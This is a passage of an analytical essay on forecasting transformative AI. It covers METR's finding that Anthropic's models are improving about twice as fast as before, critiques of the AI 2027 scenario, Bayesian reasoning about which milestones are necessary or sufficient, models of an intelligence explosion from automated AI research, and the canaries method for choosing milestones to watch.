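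### What METR found at Anthropic

That evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared five days before the update. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

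METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were nearer 1.3 or 3.

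When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Leaving out unreleased models can also change the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

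METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This second estimate matters more for *AI 2027*, because progress can speed up without AI doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which people developed to work through a problem before answering. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

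Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.) The public version also omits the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Even METR's researchers, who saw all the evidence, thought much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

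### From twice the pace to "5 months ahead"

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's two estimates into one number, a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of that, one way to calculate AI's share is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Adding 80% of the increase would give 1.8. The first calculation gives a wide range, from about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old rate to about 2.4 if it is three times the old rate.

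In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 only around spring 2027, which is why Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration "5 months ahead" of the scenario. The scenario's higher figure for the end of 2026, a speed-up of 1.9, is for software research alone. Overall progress also depends on the computing power used to train models, which AI does much less to speed up. Cotra estimates that software research would have to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. In the same proportions, an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to roughly 2.1 to 2.4 for software.

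Events were behind the scenario's schedule in August and ahead of it in November, but on different measures. The August grading compared AI with the scenario's predictions on several measures, while the November figure covers only how much AI is speeding up progress.

The new figure was unlikely under the authors' own model. In August, even its fastest version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The authors therefore tried several other ways to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

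| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AIs' research taste, meaning their judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All four methods use data about one company, and two of them use its staff's reports or figures directly, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The last method also relies on a small minority of simulations from a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong. When the simulations also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

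To raise the forecasters' probability from 4% to 50%, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The report can hardly be such strong evidence alone, because its authors wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3. The forecasters can reply that the 4% was itself a mistake, but they looked for faults in the model that would explain it and reached no firm conclusion.

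### Doubts about the November forecast

Cotra worked out what METR's finding would imply for researchers. They need computing power to test their ideas, so making software research two to three times as fast might require their own work to go four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them 12 times as fast. But Kwa had estimated a speedup of about 2.5 times for the second quarter of 2026, which would have had to quadruple in around five months to reach Cotra's estimate.

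In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, doesn't believe that AI is greatly speeding up research. He calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to avoid going back to the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to people working only about 1.3 times as fast and to overall progress about 11% faster. He expects the true effect to be only slightly larger.

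Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suspects that much of the acceleration came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments, which METR hadn't ruled out. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. The effects of computing power and AI help are hard to separate, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Davidson also thinks that some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier. He still moved strongly towards expecting early automation of research, because AI is already better at research than he had realised.

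Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares *AI 2027* with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in the scenario are more than 110 times as long as those that AI completes at either company. Most of that gap is between benchmarks and real work, since estimates on METR's scale for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The scenario is therefore about three times too high on the scale it used, which puts actual progress about half a year behind it if horizons double every four months. Naam's data are a better argument against treating long time horizons as a sign that full automation is near, a link the scenario's authors had come to doubt.

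Mowshowitz, who found METR's results unsurprising, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz thinks that the authors moved in the right direction, but that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

### Can anyone hold the authors to their forecasts?

A sceptic could say that the authors have made their forecasts impossible to prove wrong. The original milestone was the superhuman coder. Its replacement, the Automated Coder, is somewhat easier to reach, and the headline in November was about a third milestone. The authors also hadn't agreed before August 2026 on whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and had made different assumptions. Since then, they have based their dates on development going as fast as is technically feasible. They also choose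 the measures, grade the predictions and decide which old ones to drop.

They have been open about all of this, and their own posts contain most of what a critic needs. But the forecasts still aren't comparable. The fairest comparison in the table is between the January and April 2026 dates for the Automated Coder, which use the same definition and are only three months apart.

The complaint that the forecasts changed direction is weaker. The April update is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which is a fair defense. A forecaster who always moves her date later should have seen the pattern and moved it further the first time. A shift of a year and a half is also small next to the uncertainty already stated, since Lifland's 80% interval spanned more than forty years.

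Still, a forecaster who overreacts to every new model will also move in both directions. Distinguishing overreaction from sound updating requires checking whether the later forecasts were better than the ones they replaced. In late 2025 the AI 2027 forecasts were moving towards FutureSearch's 2032, and in April they moved earlier again. The lengthening in 2025 will look like a mistake if the Automated Coder arrives in 2027 or 2028, and the April reversal will look like one if it hasn't arrived by 2032.

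### Measuring with a path that has already failed

As a single prediction, *AI 2027* failed within months. The SWE-bench score and the $500 billion valuation both missed their mid-2025 dates, and by the chain rule one miss is enough to make the whole path wrong. This failure shouldn't matter to anyone interested in the authors' actual beliefs, since they never thought the whole path likely.

AI 2027 remained useful because it gave dates for so many things. Its authors describe their method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track, and then speeding up or slowing down their expectations. The trajectory can help measure progress even if its pace is wrong. In February 2026, an arrival date alone could not have shown whether AI was moving at 65% or 165% of the expected speed.

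The method works best if one underlying pace drives all the milestones, as in the two-world example. The 2025 results fit this assumption only loosely. Revenue was ahead of schedule, computing power was mostly on schedule, the valuation grew at about a third of the expected pace, and the SWE-bench score improved at about a fifth. Averaging these rates gives a rough estimate of AI's overall pace, but not of when a particular milestone will arrive. Lengthening the timeline can't correct the scenario for events that didn't depend on the pace of AI, such as China's response or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

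A constant pace is also least plausible in 2027, when the scenario has AI speeding up its own development. If that process starts, progress at 75% of the scenario's speed could soon become much faster, and if it stalls, the later dates will slip by far more than a quarter. AI 2027's authors wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

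## Which milestones may be necessary or sufficient

*AI 2027* gave dates for dozens of events, but they don't all matter equally. Transformative AI could arrive even if China never merges its leading AI projects, but its arrival is much harder to picture while AIs still struggle to write software.

A milestone is necessary if transformative AI can't arrive without it, and sufficient if transformative AI soon follows it. Hardly any real milestone is strictly either. A forecaster can show how close a milestone comes to being necessary or sufficient by estimating how likely it is to be reached if transformative AI is on the way, and how likely if not.

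### What a hit or a miss is worth

Take a forecaster who gives transformative AI by 2035 a 40% chance and is watching two milestones due by 2030. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Nearly necessary milestone | Nearly sufficient milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit if transformative AI is coming by 2035 | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a hit if it isn't | 30% | 2% |
| Overall chance of a hit | 54% | 13% |
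| Her forecast after a hit | 67% | 91% |
| Her forecast after a miss | 9% | 32% |

For a hit on the nearly necessary milestone, Bayes' rule gives

P(transformative AI given a hit) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67

Missing the nearly necessary milestone would cut a forecaster's probability of transformative AI by more than three quarters, because there was only a 10% chance of missing it if transformative AI was on course. Reaching the nearly sufficient milestone would make her almost sure of transformative AI, while missing it would lower her forecast by only eight percentage points. So a forecaster learns most from a miss when the milestone is nearly necessary, and most from a hit when it is nearly sufficient.

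On average, the nearly necessary milestone should remove about 29% of her uncertainty, compared with 13% for the nearly sufficient one, which probably won't happen by 2030.

People who argue about whether a milestone matters often disagree about one of these probabilities. Critics of a supposedly sufficient milestone usually think the 2% is far too low, because AI could reach the milestone without being close to transforming society, as happened with chess.

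### Chess, conversation and mathematics

Beating the best human chess player was not a sufficient milestone for transformative AI. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. People appear to use general intelligence to play chess well, so it seemed that a machine that played well would have it too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it couldn't do anything else, and society changed little.

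In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation. This is a harder test than chess because the judge can bring up any subject. A large industry has grown out of AI that can talk, but chatbots have held convincing conversations for years without changing society as much as the industrial revolution did. Conversation may still be nearly necessary for transformative AI, since an AI that couldn't follow instructions would be little use in an office. Because AI can already converse, today's forecasts should take that ability into account.

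Solving famous open problems in mathematics looked like a stronger candidate, because these problems seemed to need new concepts, and AI that could supply them might also speed up other sciences. In 2026 AI solved many of these problems, including Navier–Stokes.

The best objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI with tasks such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that raise economic output. They think AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems while making slow progress in messier fields.

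The economic evidence so far fits this, but it is weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey came before most of the year's mathematical results, and a few months is too soon for a proof to change an economy. A better reason for doubt is that nobody has explained how a proof about fluid equations would transform society, unless the same AI can also do research in other fields.

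### Software projects that take months

By April 2026, AIs could often complete months of software work if the results were easy to check. Greenblatt's experiments at Redwood Research suggest that this ability is far from sufficient for transformative AI. He gave AIs two software projects that would take people between three and 30 years. The AIs completed what looked like three to 12 months of that work, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research task, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

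Greenblatt sorts tasks into three groups: those an AI can check for itself as it works, those its developers can check during training but the AI can't, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks AIs do far better on the first group than on the second, and that the gap between the second and third is much smaller. When an AI can test its own work, poor judgement slows it down but rarely ruins the project.

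AIs can easily check their own work in only a small part of AI research, such as writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment, building an internal tool or trying out prompts. Most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try. Greenblatt therefore expected AIs that were very good at easily checked software tasks to speed up research moderately, until something else held it back.

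He also imagined AIs that did easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but were otherwise no better than today's. He thought even these AIs would massively speed up AI research, perhaps by running huge numbers of tiny experiments. Being good at easily checked tasks might therefore be sufficient at some extreme level, but nobody knows what level.

The ability of AI to complete long software projects is probably nearly necessary for any route to transformative AI that relies on automated AI research. AI completing months of research whose results take a lot of work to check would now be the more useful milestone.

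### Learning on the job and robots

The ability to learn on the job, as a new employee does over months of work, may be necessary because many jobs depend on knowledge nobody has written down. An AI that can't pick up that knowledge would remain a beginner. The 2043 estimate went further and required AIs to learn faster than people.

One objection is that learning on the job might come after automated AI research. The research group Forethought argues that AIs doing research in a data centre might invent a way to learn from far fewer examples, and that the method would very likely work outside the data centre too. If so, the absence of learning on the job in 2028 would be weak evidence about whether AI research was about to be automated. AIs that can't learn on the job may also get by with keeping notes, as GPT-6 Astra did in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Notes are a poor substitute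 for the practice a surgeon needs, but they may be good enough for accounting.

The 2043 estimate also requires capable robots, because the definition Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use covers nearly all valuable tasks, including cooking, building and nursing. They wrote in 2023 that robots were much worse than human bodies and that some basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of work, though they expected AGI to speed up progress.

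Whether capable robots are a necessary milestone depends on how transformative AI is defined. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" treats them as necessary, so its estimate would fall to zero if they failed to appear by then. They aren't necessary under Karnofsky's definition, which AI could meet just by doing the work of scientists. A forecaster using his definition might give transformative AI a 40% chance overall, but 30% if capable robots never arrive. Ruling out the robots would then lower the forecast by ten percentage points.

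### Why automating AI research might be enough

Full automation would mean that AI does every part of AI research and development, from choosing ideas to training the next model. The claim that this is nearly sufficient for transformative AI assumes a feedback loop, in which better AIs are better researchers and so build still better AIs. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's effect on the speed of AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains.

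*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that if AIs matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. A company can also start using better software almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

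Past technologies had feedback loops too, and most didn't explode, because discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. What matters is how much progress each increase in effort buys:

r = growth rate of AI efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Efficiency here means how little computation an AI needs to reach a given level of ability. Once AIs do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for the problems getting harder, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

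*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, according to Chan and colleagues. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could improve by the equivalent of six to 16 years of recent AI progress before reaching its limits.

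These figures come from limited historical data and simple models. Ho and Whitfill think experts disagree about an explosion mainly because the evidence is weak.

### Chips, experiments and time

Researchers need computing power to test ideas with experiments, and adding millions of AI researchers wouldn't add any chips. How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power. Suppose people's work and computing power are equally important today, and AI multiplies the work by 100 while the number of chips stays the same.

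| How thinking and chips combine | Speed-up in research |
|---|---|
| Each can fully replace the other | About 50× |
| Each can partly replace the other (Cobb–Douglas) | 10× |
| Neither can replace the other | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily chips and researchers can replace each other in AI research, and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion looks plausible. Their alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. It finds that neither can replace the other, so extra researchers may achieve little without more chips.

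Chan and colleagues say there isn't enough data to choose between the two models. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at the largest scale. But researchers have predicted the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and millions of AI researchers might get better at making such predictions.

Some improvements may also pay off only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training:

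AI capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company buys more chips.

The companies' behaviour suggests that chips are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the training workloads it analysed, the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had many other uses for the chips, though this doesn't show how much progress a given number of chips allows.

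Time could be a limit too, since training a leading model can take three months or more. A company can keep improving a model after training it, but it is unclear by how much. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises another possible limit, the difficulty of dividing work among a great many researchers and combining the results. The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that AIs can already work together on a large scale, at least when a computer can check the result.

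### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They found that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they used to measure AI ability, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

They compared this with Anthropic's record. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI was speeding up engineers at all. By spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, that is

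4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become roughly nine times as productive. The true figure is probably below 9%, because staff tend to overestimate the effect and because their work is only one input to research. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold is very uncertain. To get 15%, they assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, which makes r equal to 1. They also list a newer estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. However, research effort has probably more than tripled lately, and faster growth in effort lowers r and raises the threshold. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing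 used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

Other evidence from 2026 concerns how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of automation for the company's own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development"), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. By August, AI led about 26% of the work with people only supervising, up from under 1% in February, though none of the work was fully autonomous.

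The rise is striking, even though an Anthropic model did the grading. But if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, so 26% doesn't mean that research is a quarter of the way to an explosion. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, as long as there were enough chips. The last few tasks therefore matter most, and they are probably the hardest to automate.

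Those tasks probably include judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AIs reproduced research results about 20% of the time on one test in 2024 and had nearly mastered it 15 months later. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete.

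The speed of research is even harder to measure. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Chan and colleagues concluded that the gains weren't yet large enough for an explosion but were probably getting close. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and credited AI with most of the change.

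Forecasters disagree too. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) expects AI to take over AI research from end to end, and gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave only a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. The forecasts were made nine months apart and have different targets, so they don't directly conflict, but a person could hold both only by believing that automated research might not speed up progress much.

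### From faster research to a changed society

An explosion in AI research would not be sufficient on its own, because AI would still have to change the world outside the data centre. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was good at everything else. New drugs and materials also need physical experiments and factories. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's examples of things that no amount of intelligence can speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use.

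These two doubts can be put into numbers, again invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that full automation would make AI progress accelerate dramatically. If it did, she gives transformative AI within five years an 80% chance, and if it didn't, 40%. Then

P(transformative AI within five years) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

This is well below the 91% in the earlier example. With these numbers, even someone certain of an explosion can't get above 80%, because the remaining doubt is about the outside world. I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought it would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The models and data from 2025 and 2026 make it a serious possibility, but they don't justify his certainty.

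Transformative AI probably doesn't require automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In principle, this loop could lead to transformative AI with people still in charge of the research. It would be slower than automating the research, and it would depend on public consent. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

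### Canaries

All these candidates came from people arguing about one milestone at a time. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic way to find milestones worth watching, which they call canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

In the first step, researchers interview experts from several fields to collect possible milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers what their own methods can't do, rather than what human-level AI would require, which is outside their expertise. They also suggest asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Overcoming each of these limitations is then a possible milestone.

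The experts then draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones with many arrows leading out and bottlenecks that later milestones can't get around.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this by interviewing 25 experts about what was holding AI back from human-level performance. They drew the map themselves, so it was only an illustration. One of their three canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. They thought it would make several other abilities possible, including continual learning and revising old conclusions when new information arrives. Another was the ability to represent things as separate, abstract parts, which they expected to underlie grammar and mathematical reasoning.

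AI has since become very good at grammar and mathematics. Their map suggests that it now has such representations, but it might instead have found a way to do without them, as Deep Blue played chess well without general intelligence. It is hard to tell which, because a representation inside a model is much harder to observe than a proof. A good canary therefore needs resolution criteria as well as a central place on the map.

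Earlier proposals used more visible milestones. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an article that suggested fully autonomous driving, AI that can turn a general goal into its own learning problems, and systems that can answer complex questions in conversation as milestones. Chatbots now do the last routinely. Without a map of how milestones connect, it isn't clear what any of the three should lead to.

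A map also makes disagreements more specific. Two people with the same arrival date may disagree about a particular arrow on the map, and research might settle that long before the date. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the method has risks. Errors in the map could misdirect attention, and AI developers could use an accurate map to decide what to work on next. They suggest setting a low bar for what counts as a canary because they would rather have some false alarms than miss an important change.

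### Early warnings and decisive ones

| Milestone | Reached by late 2026? | Nearly necessary? | Nearly sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Yes, in 1997 | No | No |
| Convincing conversation | Yes, by most standards | Probably | No |
| Solving famous open problems in mathematics | Yes, many | No | Probably not |
| Months of easily checked software work | Yes, often | Probably, for routes through automated research | Only at some extreme level |
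| Learning on the job | Not as people do | For many jobs, but it may come late | No |
| Cheap, capable robots | No | Only if transformation requires physical work | No |
| Full automation of AI research | No | Probably not | Perhaps, and more likely than any other here |

No milestone that AI has already reached has proved sufficient for transformative AI. This is partly unavoidable, because if one had been, transformative AI would probably be here by now. The strongest remaining candidate for a sufficient milestone might come only a year or two before transformative AI, or less if the estimates of an intelligence explosion are right.

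Cremer and Whittlestone's method assumes there will be time to act between a canary and the development it warns of, though they admit there may sometimes be very little. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, so governments can't wait until AI research is automated to start building them. Outsiders may also learn late that a milestone has been reached. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed it. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

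In the earlier example, a milestone that was 90% likely if transformative AI was coming and 2% likely if not would raise the forecast to 97% if reached and lower it to 6% if missed. Such a milestone would be almost as decisive as the arrival of transformative AI itself, but it would probably not come much earlier.

Waiting for a supposedly necessary milestone carries a different risk, because AI may bypass it. If the forecaster had called her milestone strictly necessary, a miss in 2030 would have reduced her forecast to zero, and by Bayes' rule no later evidence could have raised it again. Because she allowed a 10% chance that transformative AI was coming by another route or on a later schedule, her forecast after the miss was 9%.

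She could instead rely on several weaker milestones that come earlier. Suppose each of three is only one and a half times as likely to happen if transformative AI is coming as if it isn't. Seeing one happen would raise her probability from 40% to 50%, and seeing all three would raise it to about 69%, slightly more than seeing the nearly necessary milestone happen. But the 69% figure holds only if the three are separate pieces of evidence. If all of them measure how well AI writes software, the second and third add very little.
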